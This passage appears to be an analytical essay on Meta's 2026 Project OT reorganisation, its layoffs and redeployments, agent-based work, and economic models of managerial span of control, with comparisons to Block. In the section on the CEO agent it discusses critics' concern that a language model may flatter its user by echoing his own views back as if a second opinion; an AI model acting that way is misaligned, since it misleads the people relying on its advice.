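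In total, about 15,000 people, almost a fifth of the workforce, had lost or changed their jobs within days. Despite the cancelled wave, a large part of the planned reorganisation did happen in some teams. According to Orosz, product and infrastructure teams lost 20–30% of their engineers to data-labelling work, in which people prepare examples for training AI models. Together with the layoffs of about 10%, this matches the 30–40% cuts he says some teams suffered. Some of the engineers who moved had been the only people who knew their old team's systems in detail.

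Accounts differ on where the 7,000 people went. Tronco says they all joined Applied AI. However, *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit had only about 6,500 people in mid-June, and Meta refers to "several newly-established teams". Probably most of them joined Applied AI and a smaller number went to other new groups.

### Meta's account

Meta acknowledged Project OT when Reuters asked about it. The company described it as a year-long effort to cut costs, redesign team structures and move staff into priority areas such as producing training data for its AI models. It confirmed that it had plans for two waves and that the most drastic scenarios would have reduced some teams by up to 60%.

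Meta disputed what those scenarios meant, saying that the 60% figure applied only to certain teams and that it never intended to cut its whole workforce by that much. Several major units were outside the exercise, though the company declined to say which ones were in it. Every scenario included the option of giving people other work instead of laying them off. Leaders cancelled the second wave before working out how many people would lose their jobs. The company said the exercise led it to move thousands of employees to priority work on new teams. "Ultimately, we didn’t move forward with every scenario from the exercise," Meta told Reuters, adding that nobody had ever assumed it would.

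Much of this is plausible. Large companies do draw up plans they never carry out, and a team can shrink by 60% without 60% of its members losing their jobs. In May, Meta moved almost as many people as it laid off, which also supports the point about redeployment.

The account is weaker as a description of how serious the plan was. Meta had set a month for each wave of layoffs and carried out the first. Its statement that leaders had not settled the number of November layoffs is compatible with the human-resources executive's projection, which was an early estimate. But the estimate shows that someone in a position to know expected the layoffs to be far larger than the 10% cut Meta made in May. Orosz suspects that the company was heading for an overall cut of 30–40%, though no document quoted by Reuters gives such a figure.

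### Why Zuckerberg changed course

Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave, but it reported three pressures on him at the time. Employees were in open revolt over the AI programme, internal data suggested that agents were not delivering the hoped-for productivity gains, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its enormous spending on AI.

Some retellings present these circumstances as causes. The introduction to the Politis article attributes the decision to employees' backlash and disappointing results from AI, although the article later acknowledges that Reuters did not know the reason. The Next Web similarly writes that Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short. Either explanation could be right, but Meta may also have simply wanted to announce some good news on a day when staff morale was especially low.

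Zuckerberg came closest to an explanation at a staff meeting in July, when he conceded that over at least the previous four months the development of agents "hasn’t really accelerated in the way that we expected". By his own account, then, the technology had been behind schedule since at least March, before he made his decision in May. However, he was speaking about the pace of agents in general, and he still expected the benefits to arrive within three to six months. A delay of that length would be a reason to postpone a November wave, but less obviously a reason to abandon it.

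### Repairs in the summer

After the layoffs, Zuckerberg wrote to the remaining staff that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", and he promised more stability. Headlines soon made his statement sound firmer, including *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026* (Gupta, 2026). But he had stated only an expectation about company-wide layoffs in 2026, which did not cover cuts in single teams or anything after December.

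By mid-June Zuckerberg had also admitted that Meta "made mistakes" in the overhaul, IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* reports. He acknowledged concerns about how much Meta now asked of its managers, Gupta writes, and announced more spending on team-building.

The problems centred on Applied AI. Many of the engineers there had not chosen to join, and they objected to labelling data. Even Bosworth, who led the company's AI transformation, called the reorganisation "atrocious". Executives let some of the engineers return to their previous teams and paused a programme that recorded employees' mouse movements to train agents. *Mark Zuckerberg Faces Andrew Bosworth Criticism Over 'Atrocious' AI Rollout* (Cole, 2026) also mentions "manager caps" in connection with the promised repairs. If the phrase means a limit on the number of people under each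 manager, Meta was already retreating from the 50-to-one rule in June. However, the wording is ambiguous, and no other source used here reports it.

Better evidence of a retreat came in September, when Business Insider, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Applied AI had begun asking individual contributors whether they would like to become managers. Some had been managers before Meta moved them into the unit. The offer was voluntary, and nobody has reported how many people accepted. Meta would need 130 more managers to cut the average number of people per manager from 50 to 25 in a group of 6,500. That would double the number of front-line managers, but each would still have about three times as many people as in a conventional team of eight.

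The request is notable because Meta had designed Applied AI from the start to run with very few managers, and within about six months it was looking for more.

### Meta at the end of 2026

Meta has nonetheless continued to organise work around agents. Soon after the Reuters investigation, Orosz noted that the company had moved its internal communication to Slack, a commercial messaging service, so that agents could work with it more easily. In October, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presented a new app for conversations in Facebook groups as the product of "a whole new way of working". Zuckerberg has also kept to the idea of smaller companies, writing in a 6,500-word essay on the future of AI that "company sizes may shrink", although he predicted plenty of jobs overall.

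It is unclear how many pods remain. Reuters' count of at least 11 units dates from June, and no later count appears to be public. The cancellation of the November wave did not require any unit to give up its pods, and the September request for managers concerned Applied AI. The Forum app is only indirect evidence, since engineers can build software with agents whatever their job title or manager. Reuters could not find out what further restructuring Meta now plans.

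Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025. Meta (2026) reported 75,472 at the end of June 2026, but this included about 8,000 people it had laid off in May who were still on the payroll. By 30 September the number had fallen to 66,775, 15% lower than a year before, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026).

Over those nine months Meta's workforce shrank by 12,090 people, about 4,000 more than it laid off in May. Meta had also cut several hundred jobs in Reality Labs, recruiting and sales earlier in the year. Most of the others probably resigned or were dismissed individually and were not replaced, which would fit Meta's decision to scrap 6,000 open positions. So even without a second wave of layoffs, Meta made much of the 25% reduction that the human-resources executive had projected.

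The same figures suggest that Zuckerberg's assurance held at least until the end of September. If all 8,000 people laid off in May had left the payroll by then, the rest of the workforce had shrunk by only about 700, or 1%, since June, which ordinary resignations could easily explain. Meta does not appear to have announced another company-wide layoff by early December.

On 21 October, Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion, up 26% from a year earlier, but operating income fell by 37% to $13 billion. The main cause of the fall was a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Gerut (2026) calculates in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that operating income would have been $22.9 billion without the charge, which is about 11% more than a year earlier.

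One stated aim of Project OT was to cut costs, but Meta's costs rose by 68%. Without the settlement charge they still rose by about 36%, while the number of employees fell by 15%. Meta was spending far more on chips and data centres than it saved on salaries. Capital spending, most of it connected with AI, reached $34.9 billion in the quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year before, and free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) was −$2.1 billion.

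## Meta's case for fewer layers and smaller teams

Zuckerberg's main argument to investors was that agents let a few people do what used to take a large team, and that Meta should rebuild itself around those people. He put little weight on salary savings, which can be only a small part of the case for reorganising because Meta's total costs rose in 2026 even as its workforce shrank.

### What Zuckerberg and Li told investors

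Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the official transcript of the January call, contains Zuckerberg's first full statement of the case. He said Meta wanted to be the best place for individuals to have a large impact, so it was paying for AI tools, "elevating individual contributors, and flattening teams".

Later in the call he explained why he thought individuals mattered more than before. He said employees who had adopted agents were already far more productive, and there was "a big delta" between those who used them well and those who did not. If he is right, a company gains a lot by hiring the people who are best with agents. But they can use agents anywhere, including at their own start-ups. Zuckerberg responded that only a few companies could put these people's work in front of billions of users. Flattening was therefore partly a way to recruit, since a talented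 engineer might accept a job at a very large company if it let her work as she would at a small one.

Zuckerberg went further in April. In Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said that in a growing number of cases, one or two people had built in a week what would once have taken dozens of people months. He said Meta would build "the next evolution of our company" around such people, reward them accordingly and keep teams no bigger than necessary. He did not name the cases. They were presumably among the most impressive he had heard of, so they show what agents can do at their best but are weak evidence of what an ordinary team can do with them.

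On the same call, Zuckerberg denied that AI would replace people, saying it would amplify what they could do. A few minutes later Susan Li, the chief financial officer, confirmed that Meta would cut jobs in May. These statements can be reconciled because his argument, like the playbook, supports small teams but does not establish how many of them Meta should have.

Li came close to admitting this when she said that the cut would help Meta move faster and offset some of its investment. When an analyst asked how much of the cut came from AI and how much from a wish to stay lean, Li did not give a breakdown. She said Meta did not know its optimal future size and leaned towards using AI to build more products than before.

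### Start-ups and ideas from below

Another reason was to match the efficiency of competing AI start-ups, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report, though this is the Journal's wording rather than Zuckerberg's. The concern is reasonable, because Meta's job titles and approval processes dated from a time when people wrote all the code.

Large teams also spend a lot of time keeping their members informed. A team of 15 contains 105 pairs of people who may need to talk (15 × 14 ÷ 2), while a pod of four contains six. This is an old argument in software engineering, and agents strengthen it if they let the pod of four finish the same product, but less so if Meta divides one product among several pods that then have to coordinate.

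Naomi Gleit offers a different defence, that many of the ideas came from below. She is not neutral, since her duties include overseeing Meta's AI transformation, according to Tech:NYC's *Naomi Gleit*. But another executive has described an example. Lenny's Newsletter reports that Jagjit Chawla, a vice-president of product, and some of his colleagues had built themselves personal assistants that wrote nightly briefings and sorted their inboxes. Meta later turned these into standard tools that any employee could switch on.

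Chawla also said that Meta released three new apps in one summer. The ideas were old, as someone had proposed a separate app for part of Facebook every few months during his six years at Meta. This is good evidence for Zuckerberg's view that the cost of building had held Meta back, though it does not show that users wanted the apps.

Product managers had been putting their own code into live products, a part of the new way of working that Chawla no longer thought was wise. He now thought they should use code only to illustrate an idea and then hand it to an engineer, even though agents had made it possible for one person to do both jobs, which was the premise of the "builder" title.

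### Zuckerberg's August essay

Zuckerberg made the case most broadly in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, the 6,500-word essay he signed on 10 August 2026. Most of it concerns who should control superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He argues that everyone should have it, because people with competing interests would then check each other, whereas a single company, government or AI system that held it alone would be dangerous. Chan and Ortutay (2026) put the same point in their headline, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

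Zuckerberg expects small groups of people with agents to run companies "at significant scale". He predicts that there will still be plenty of jobs because there will be many more companies. He compares the change in company size with the earlier shift from industrial giants to technology companies.

He also offers an economic reason why AI need not eliminate jobs. Computing power will always be limited, so using it for one purpose means giving up another. If AI can invent very valuable things, its owners will earn more by using it to invent them than to automate work that people already do. The argument depends on how cheap automation becomes. If an agent can do a clerk's work for a few dollars a day, a company can afford both automation and invention.

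The prediction about jobs also depends on demand growing a great deal. If pods of four replaced teams of 15 throughout an industry, demand for its work would have to reach 3.75 times its current level to keep total employment the same. Demand has grown that much in some industries when prices fell, but Zuckerberg gives no estimate for software or any other industry.

Zuckerberg writes that people will have a much harder transition if the leading AI companies focus on automating knowledge work, yet Project OT was a plan to automate much of the knowledge work of Meta's own staff. He could reply that Meta sells tools for individuals and that its internal organisation is a separate matter, but employees who lost their jobs in May would have reason to find that distinction unconvincing.

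His argument about the balance of power also applies inside a company. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court. A chief executive whose agent can search the whole company has a similar advantage over a manager who can search only her own team's files. Giving every employee an agent would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it, because each agent could still search only what its owner is allowed to read.

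Zuckerberg makes one remark in the essay about his own agent, writing that it "flags interesting information and helps me prototype ideas", before turning to examples from his private life. He does not say whether the information concerns Meta or whether this is the CEO agent. If it is, by August the agent had begun choosing what to bring to his attention as well as answering questions.

### An agent for everyone

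On 29 July, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said it was "extremely unlikely" that billions of people would not have a personal agent in five years. The agent would understand its owner's goals and work towards them day and night, in areas such as health, money, hobbies and careers. The title of Stanciuc's *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent* (2026) presents this as a firm prediction, but Zuckerberg was less definite about the date, adding "or whatever period of time you want" after "five years from now". His forecast was also about the whole market, as he thought it almost inevitable that some company would build such an agent.

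Meta launched Muse soon afterwards. Veiga reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. To reach two billion by July 2031, Muse alone would have to double its accounts about every seven and a half months. Meta has managed growth on that scale before, and other companies' agents would also count towards the forecast. However, the number of accounts is a weak measure of use, particularly in the first weeks after a launch.

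Zuckerberg's plan to pay for this has several parts. In the essay, he promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who wanted more computing power. In June, an article listed on The Information's *Meta* page reported that the company was considering charging up to $200 a month for Hatch, a planned consumer agent. In October, Zuckerberg expected Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026). Stanciuc reasonably calls the July forecast a business plan as well as a prediction. In the quarter Zuckerberg was presenting, Meta's free cash flow had fallen by 91% to $784 million.

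Meta also offered agents to businesses, and by July more than a million businesses were using them each week to talk to customers or complete sales. Zuckerberg wanted these agents to also summarise customers' conversations, tell the owner what had happened overnight and point out what customers were asking for, which would give the owner of a small shop something like a CEO agent.

On 28 September, Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a new operation to help businesses use AI to grow, and said Chirantan "CJ" Desai would join to lead it.

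### Meta's staff as test users

Meta's programme for its own staff was partly a trial of products it might sell, though it seems to have planned to sell them only later. In April Zuckerberg said he had nothing against offering coding tools but that they were not Meta's primary focus. In July he told analysts that Meta had been building coding and productivity tools partly because it needed versions tuned to its own work. Now that it had them, he saw a large opportunity to offer them to other businesses.

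Internal use is a good test of some things, such as whether an agent loses track of a long task or shows people files they should not see. Tens of thousands of employees will soon discover such faults and can complain to the engineers who built the agent. A failure is also less embarrassing than it would be with a paying customer. Busy people had chosen to keep using Chawla's home-made assistants before Meta adopted them, a sign that they were useful.

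It is a much poorer test of whether the public will want an agent. Zuckerberg said in July that agents succeeded first in coding because engineers are technical and will put up with some effort to make them work, whereas a product for billions of people has to work immediately. In April he had said that he would give few of the agents then available to his mother. Meta's employees also pay nothing for their tools, and their performance reviews gave them a reason to use the tools.

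Other large companies resemble Meta more closely, so Meta's experience should be more useful to the Enterprise Platform. But a customer would want to know whether the tools improved Meta's results. Meta now has a commercial reason to say they did, so its statements after September about its transformation also serve as advertising.

### Why one manager might be enough for 50 people

Zuckerberg has not offered a theory of why a company with agents needs fewer managers, but one from economics fits his case well. Luis Garicano set it out in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000).

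In Garicano's model, managers exist to solve problems that workers cannot. Teaching every worker to solve rare problems would be wasteful, because most would hardly ever use that knowledge. Workers therefore learn to solve the common problems and refer the rest to a manager, who can use the rarer knowledge to help many workers.

Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and can solve a share F of them. The worker refers the remaining share, 1 − F, and each referral takes up a fraction h of the manager's day. A manager with n workers receives n(1 − F) problems a day and spends hn(1 − F) of the day on them. The manager runs out of time when this reaches 1, so the largest possible span of control is

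n = 1 / (h(1 − F)).

If workers solve half their problems and each referral takes a fifth of the manager's day, a manager can supervise 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10 workers. If they solve 80% and a referral takes a tenth of a day, the number is 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50, the limit Meta set in Applied AI.

Agents could plausibly change both quantities. An engineer who gets an answer from Second Brain asks her manager one fewer question, which raises F. When she does need the manager, an agent can collect the relevant documents and summarise the problem, which lowers h. Halving h doubles the span, and raising F from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies it by 2.5, so the two changes together make it five times as large. This is the best theoretical support for Meta's plan, because moderate improvements could justify what looks like an extreme ratio.

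Meta has not published what share of problems its workers solve without help, or how long its managers spend on each problem referred to them. If each referral took a fifth of a day, workers would have to solve 90% of their problems themselves for one manager to handle the referrals from 50 of them.

Some agents do reach such levels on narrow tasks. Meta reported in July that Movida, a Brazilian car-rental company, had used a Meta agent to take bookings on WhatsApp. In one month the agent resolved 85% of conversations without human help. At that rate, the same staff could cover nearly seven times as many conversations (1 ÷ 0.15) if the ones left to them took no longer than average. They probably took longer, since an agent tends to resolve the simple bookings and leave the disputes.

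The same thing could happen to managers. If agents deal with the easy questions, the average referral will be harder and h may rise. Agents may also give each worker more problems to refer. An engineer who starts twice as many projects needs twice as many decisions about them. If each worker meets m problems a day, the span becomes 1/(hm(1 − F)). The table uses invented values to show how much these assumptions matter.

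| Assumption | h | F | m | Span of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| Referrals take half as long | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| Workers solve more problems | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 25 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 50 |
| Both, but workers meet twice as many problems | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2 | 25 |
| Workers solve more, but referrals are harder | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 17 |

Meta shows some sign of the extra load. In *How Meta Is Reinventing Product Management*, Nikhyl interviewed Chawla about his work. According to the summary published with the interview, ideas have become easy to produce, and the job is now to judge them. As a result, product managers are increasingly the bottleneck. They are not necessarily anyone's boss, but they do part of the work of Garicano's managers by deciding questions that others bring them.

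Another difficulty is that agents sometimes give wrong answers. A worker who accepts one doesn't take the problem to her manager, so the manager's workload looks lighter than it should. Suppose workers stop asking their manager about 80% of their problems, but the agent is wrong about one in eight of those. Only 70% of the problems have then been solved without the manager. If the other 10% eventually reach the manager, the span falls from 50 to 33, assuming the mistakes take no longer to fix than the original questions would have taken to answer.

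Raising F also costs money. In Garicano's model, companies pay for training, while Meta pays partly for computing power. Li named the cost of using other companies' AI models as one of the main reasons Meta's expenses rose in the second quarter, though some of that money may have gone toward features for users.

The formula leaves out everything managers do besides solving problems. It can show that a manager would have time to answer 50 people's questions, but those people may also need other things from a manager.

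### Whether decisions move up or down

Zuckerberg says that flattening gives individuals more power. Garicano's theory implies that whether it does depends on the kind of technology a company adopts. When technology makes information easier to get, workers can solve more problems themselves, and decisions move down. When it makes communication easier, workers can ask someone above them and need to know less themselves, so decisions move up. Both kinds can widen managers' span of control, so a flat organisation chart does not show who makes the decisions.

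Nicholas Bloom, Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tested this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014), using data on American and European manufacturers. Planning software that gives plant managers data on production and stock was associated with more autonomy for those managers, and design and manufacturing software was associated with more autonomy for workers on the factory floor. Both were also associated with wider spans of control. Internal data networks, which make communication easier, were associated with less autonomy for both groups.

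Companies that trust their plant managers might also be more likely to buy them planning software, which would produce the same pattern even if the software had no effect. Bloom and colleagues therefore used differences in access that had little to do with management style. One was a company's distance from where SAP, the German firm that led the market for planning software, was founded. Another was how much telecommunications costs differed between countries because of regulation. The results were in the same direction, though factories with early internal networks are very different from Meta's software teams.

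Second Brain resembles the planning software when an engineer uses it, because she can find out why another team made a choice and then make her own decision without asking anyone. My Claw only partly resembles the planning software, because it can send messages as well as search files.

The CEO agent also looks like an information technology, because it retrieves answers from records, but its user is at the top of the company. The planning software moved decisions to plant managers because they received the information. By the same logic, an agent that gives Zuckerberg the details of a project should move decisions about it to him. For the company, this works like making communication easier, because the agent carries knowledge from the people who have it to the person with the most authority. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's work on authority in organisations suggests a drawback, since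 subordinates may make less effort to inform themselves if their boss can easily overrule them.

So the tools for employees support Zuckerberg's claim about individuals, but his own agent may work against it, depending on how he uses its answers. He could ask about a delayed product and then leave the team alone, which would keep him better informed without harming the team. But if he follows up with instructions, he will be managing the team himself in place of the layers of managers it lost. He spends five to ten hours a week on coding and technical reviews, which suggests that he likes to be involved in details.

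### Jack Dorsey's version at Block

Jack Dorsey, the head of the payments company Block, has gone further than Zuckerberg in both argument and action. In February 2026 he announced that Block would cut its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He said the business was strong, and that AI tools combined with smaller, flatter teams had changed what it means to build and run a company. He preferred one large cut to several rounds of smaller ones.

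Dorsey and the venture capitalist Roelof Botha explained the theory in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* (2026). They argue that hierarchies, from the Roman army onwards, have existed mainly to route information, because one person can manage only a few others. Block's staff already record most of their work digitally, so AI could use those records to build a continuously updated picture of the company. Everyone could consult it, so Block would no longer need a permanent layer of middle managers to pass information along.

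Their manager differs from Garicano's, who is valuable because she knows how to solve rare problems. An agent that reads the company's records can replace much of managers' work if they mostly relay information, but it only helps them work faster if they mostly solve hard problems. Meta's plan relies on both effects, since it removes managers who passed information up to Zuckerberg and requires the remaining ones to answer questions from many more people.

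Block's cut is the more drastic experiment, but it is hard to learn from. The jump in its share price after the announcement shows that investors expected higher profits, not that the new structure works. Higher profit per employee would not show that either. If Block's gross profit stayed the same, cutting the workforce from 10,000 to 6,000 would raise gross profit per employee by 67%, whether or not anyone used AI.

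Block may also have had too many employees to begin with. It grew rapidly during the pandemic, and Dorsey has acknowledged that it hired too many people and built separate structures for its two main businesses, Square and Cash App. A company in that position could cut thousands of jobs and keep running without help from agents. A fairer test would be how well Block develops new products and keeps its services reliable over several years with 6,000 people, compared with similar companies that kept their managers.

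## The case that managers do work an agent leaves out

Dorsey treats managers mainly as carriers of information, and Garicano treats them as people who solve rare problems. Neither theory accounts well for a manager who tells the chief executive that he is asking the wrong question. Critics of the CEO agent think this is a large part of a manager's job.

### Two kinds of friction

Northwestern University professors Julio Ottino, an engineer, and Brian Uzzi, a specialist in leadership, made this case in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI* (2026), a month after the Reuters investigation. They distinguish two things that slow an organisation down. Coordination friction comes from the mechanics of working together, such as scheduling, approvals and reconciling different teams' figures. Cognitive friction comes from people reaching different conclusions from the same evidence because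 their experiences or assumptions differ.

Ottino and Uzzi are happy for AI to reduce coordination friction, and there is a lot of it. Danielle Perszyk, a cognitive scientist at Amazon, said at a conference that managers spend a lot of their time bogged down in digital tools and administration (Fortune, 2025). Amazon, Moderna and McKinsey were already removing layers of management. If managers did nothing else, an agent that took over this work would leave little reason to keep them.

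But Ottino and Uzzi argue that layers of management also supply cognitive friction, because each person between a project and the chief executive adds an interpretation. One may challenge the premise of a question, and another may remember that the company tried the same thing three years ago. An agent that bypasses these people answers sooner, but without their objections.

In the invented Heron example, the chief executive asks whether the product will ship in June. A good agent would find the engineer's message and report that the team no longer believes it will. The head of hardware might add that June is a bad target anyway, because the last product the company rushed out for the summer came back with faulty batteries. The chief executive hadn't asked about that, and perhaps nobody wrote it down.

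Good managers surely do this, but Ottino and Uzzi give no evidence of how often ordinary ones do, and an employee who wants a promotion has reasons to keep quiet. Ottino and Uzzi also acknowledge that the higher someone rises, the more other people filter the information that reaches him, and they worry that an agent could make an isolated chief executive more isolated. This filtering also weakens their case, because if layers of management already remove most of the dissent, an agent that bypasses them has less to leave out.

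They also fear that an agent that has learned from its user's earlier questions and preferences may return his own views to him in a more articulate and persuasive form, and that he may mistake them for a second opinion. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the CEO agent adapts to Zuckerberg in this way. Even if it does not, it could still reflect his views, because language models tend to agree with their users. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) examines this tendency in business decisions.

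How much this matters depends on what he asks. If he asks "When will Heron ship?", the agent can find the engineer's message in the records and give him information he did not have. If he asks "Should we cancel Heron?", the records don't contain the answer, so the model has more room to follow his lead. The CEO agent's only reported use is retrieving answers, so the headline phrase "outsourcing his thinking" goes further than the known facts support.

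Ottino and Uzzi suggest that this kind of self-reference may help explain what went wrong at Meta, but this is speculation. Executives devised Project OT at a retreat after studying start-ups in Asia, and no one has reported that the agent played any part.

### Uncertainty absorption

A company can misinform its chief executive even when everyone in it is honest, through what James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption in their 1958 book *Organizations*. Someone studies the evidence, draws a conclusion and passes on only the conclusion. The person who receives it has little chance of judging whether it is right.

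Suppose Heron needs a battery, finished software and a safety certificate, and the manager responsible for each thinks there is an 80% chance of having it by June. All three tell their director that they are on track, and the director tells the chief executive that Heron is on track. Each of these reports is honest and reasonable. But if the three risks are independent, the chance of a June launch is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. If the summer range consists of four such products, the chance that they all arrive on time is about 7%.

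This supports Zuckerberg, because fewer layers mean fewer points at which doubts can disappear. An agent that reads the three managers' own notes might also recover the original estimates.

Absorbing uncertainty is also useful work, which supports Zuckerberg's critics. No chief executive can read the doubts of more than 60,000 people, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. A manager who has worked with a team for years knows which engineer worries about everything and which one complains only when a project is in real trouble. The agent has to make the same kind of selection. When it turns twelve messages into one sentence, it also absorbs uncertainty, and it does in a single step what several managers did in turn. It has the advantage of being able to link to the messages, but this helps only if the chief executive opens them.

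March and Simon saw that whoever summarises information gains influence, because everyone above has to rely on that person's conclusions. By the same logic, the engineers who write the CEO agent's instructions would gain some of the influence that Meta's middle managers lose.

Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, applies a similar idea to companies that use AI. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. The decision may still be bad, because the analyst's assumptions and a colleague's dissent were lost between the assessment and the approval. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often the loss occurs or whether AI makes it worse.

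Hill usefully distinguishes between losing doubts and shortening text. A long report can bury the condition a plan depends on, while a one-line summary can keep it: "June, if the batteries arrive by 10 April, which two engineers doubt." A company could instruct its agent to write this way, which would probably be easier than teaching several thousand managers to do so.

Instructions about summaries do not help when no one has asked the question. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on research into attention in organisations. According to that research, decisions often fail because nobody notices a problem or passes it upwards, rather than because someone analyses it badly. Managers do a lot of this noticing, though the agent Zuckerberg mentioned in his August essay may do some too.

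### How a well-informed boss can discourage her staff

The information that reaches the chief executive may also affect everyone else. In a model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, when a boss finds out more about her subordinates' work, they may find out less themselves.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who knows little about a project will usually approve what her subordinate proposes, since her own choice might well be worse, so he has real authority even though she has the right to decide. Once she is informed, she picks the project she prefers and he loses his real authority.

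Let E be the chance that the boss learns which projects are good, and e the chance that the subordinate does. The subordinate chooses e by deciding how hard to look. If the company adopts his favorite project, he gains b, which could be experience, reputation or the pleasure of doing it. Assume that looking reduces his payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit of effort reduces it by more than the last.

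His search makes a difference only if the boss remains uninformed, which has probability 1 − E. His expected gain from searching is therefore (1 − E)eb − e²/2, and this is largest when

e = (1 − E)b.

The chance that at least one of them finds a good project is 1 − (1 − E)(1 − e). The table sets b at 0.8. Its last column gives the expected value to the boss, not counting the effort of her own search, if her favorite project is worth 1 to her and his favorite is worth 0.5 to her on average.

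| Situation | E | e | Chance that someone finds a good project | Value to the boss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss never looks | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Boss seldom informed | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Boss often informed | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Boss often informed, but subordinate decides | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

When E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the boss knows three times as much, but the subordinate's effort halves and the chance that either of them finds a good project barely changes. E would have to reach 0.75 before that chance was as high as it is when she never looks.

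The subordinate slacks off only when he expects the boss to find the answer without him, not out of resentment. The formula for e would be the same if he agreed with every choice she made.

The boss still does better with more information. Her value rises from 0.46 to 0.66 because she gets her own favorite project more often. If she and her manager always wanted the same project, that advantage would vanish and her value would rise only from 0.71 to 0.73. Under this model, a chief executive has a decent reason to build an agent if he distrusts his managers, but hardly any if he trusts them.

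These results rest on the assumptions that the subordinate's pay does not depend on performance, that the boss always overrules him when she knows enough to do so, and that she learns about projects independently of him, for instance by doing her own research. Aghion and Tirole show that performance pay would make the subordinate search harder, and the share awards common at technology companies may have some of that effect.

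A CEO agent breaks the last of these assumptions, because it mostly finds what employees have written. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make the similar point that answers from language models in general derive from text that other people wrote, even though a user seems to be dealing only with a machine.

To adapt the model, suppose the boss can learn only what the subordinate has already discovered, and her agent brings her a share r of his discoveries. He gets his full benefit b when a discovery does not reach her, and half of it on average when it does and she chooses. His best effort is then e = b(1 − r/2). As r rises from 0.2 to 0.6, his effort falls from 0.72 to 0.56. The drop is smaller than before because his work is no longer redundant, but nobody makes up for it, so the chance of finding a good project falls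 by the same amount. The boss's value rises only from 0.43 to 0.45, so on these numbers an agent that only reads what staff have found gives her more control but almost no other benefit.

None of this applies when everyone knows in advance what the subordinate should do. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of tax cheats and embezzlers, where more checking does improve behavior. An agent that tracked whether the Heron team met its deadlines might well make the team more punctual, even if it also discouraged the engineers from searching for a better battery.

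The same theory also supports very wide spans of control. A boss with too many subordinates cannot look closely into anyone's work, so subordinates can expect to keep the projects they find. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation always overloads its bosses somewhat, because overload makes a boss's promise not to interfere believable. If a manager's attention gives her E = 0.5 with ten subordinates, spreading it evenly over 50 gives E = 0.1, and each person's effort rises from 0.40 to 0.72. That is a better argument for Meta's 50-to-one groups than any the company has made in public. But it works only if the manager cannot see what everyone is doing. Meta was trying to widen spans and make employees' work searchable at the same time, and an agent that let a manager search 50 people's files in a minute would undo the effect.

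A boss can restore some of the lost effort by giving the subordinate the right to decide. In the last row of the table, the subordinate chooses whenever he is informed, and his effort recovers to 0.56. But the boss's value falls to 0.54, so she might not want to do this. She could also keep the right to decide and build a reputation for using it only on important matters. Aghion and Tirole think this can work for a patient boss who deals with many subordinates, though she will always be tempted to step in once she knows the details.

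Their model also predicts when people will withhold information. A subordinate will give the boss a tip that would help her investigate only if the share of his benefit that he keeps when she decides is larger than his effort, e. If that share is 0.5, he withholds the tip when E is 0.2 and e is 0.64. He is willing to share it when E is 0.6 and e has dropped to 0.32, because he no longer has much to protect. At Meta, an employee could withhold information simply by leaving a plan out of any file that an agent can index.

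### What happened when large companies removed layers

The best-known evidence on delayering comes from surveys of more than 300 large American companies, which the consulting firm Hewitt Associates collected between 1986 and 1999. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf used the surveys' records of managers' job descriptions, pay and reporting lines to count levels of management, instead of trusting what companies announced.

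They found that hierarchies were becoming flatter. The number of people who reported directly to the chief executive rose significantly, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. More division heads reported directly to the chief executive, and more became company officers.

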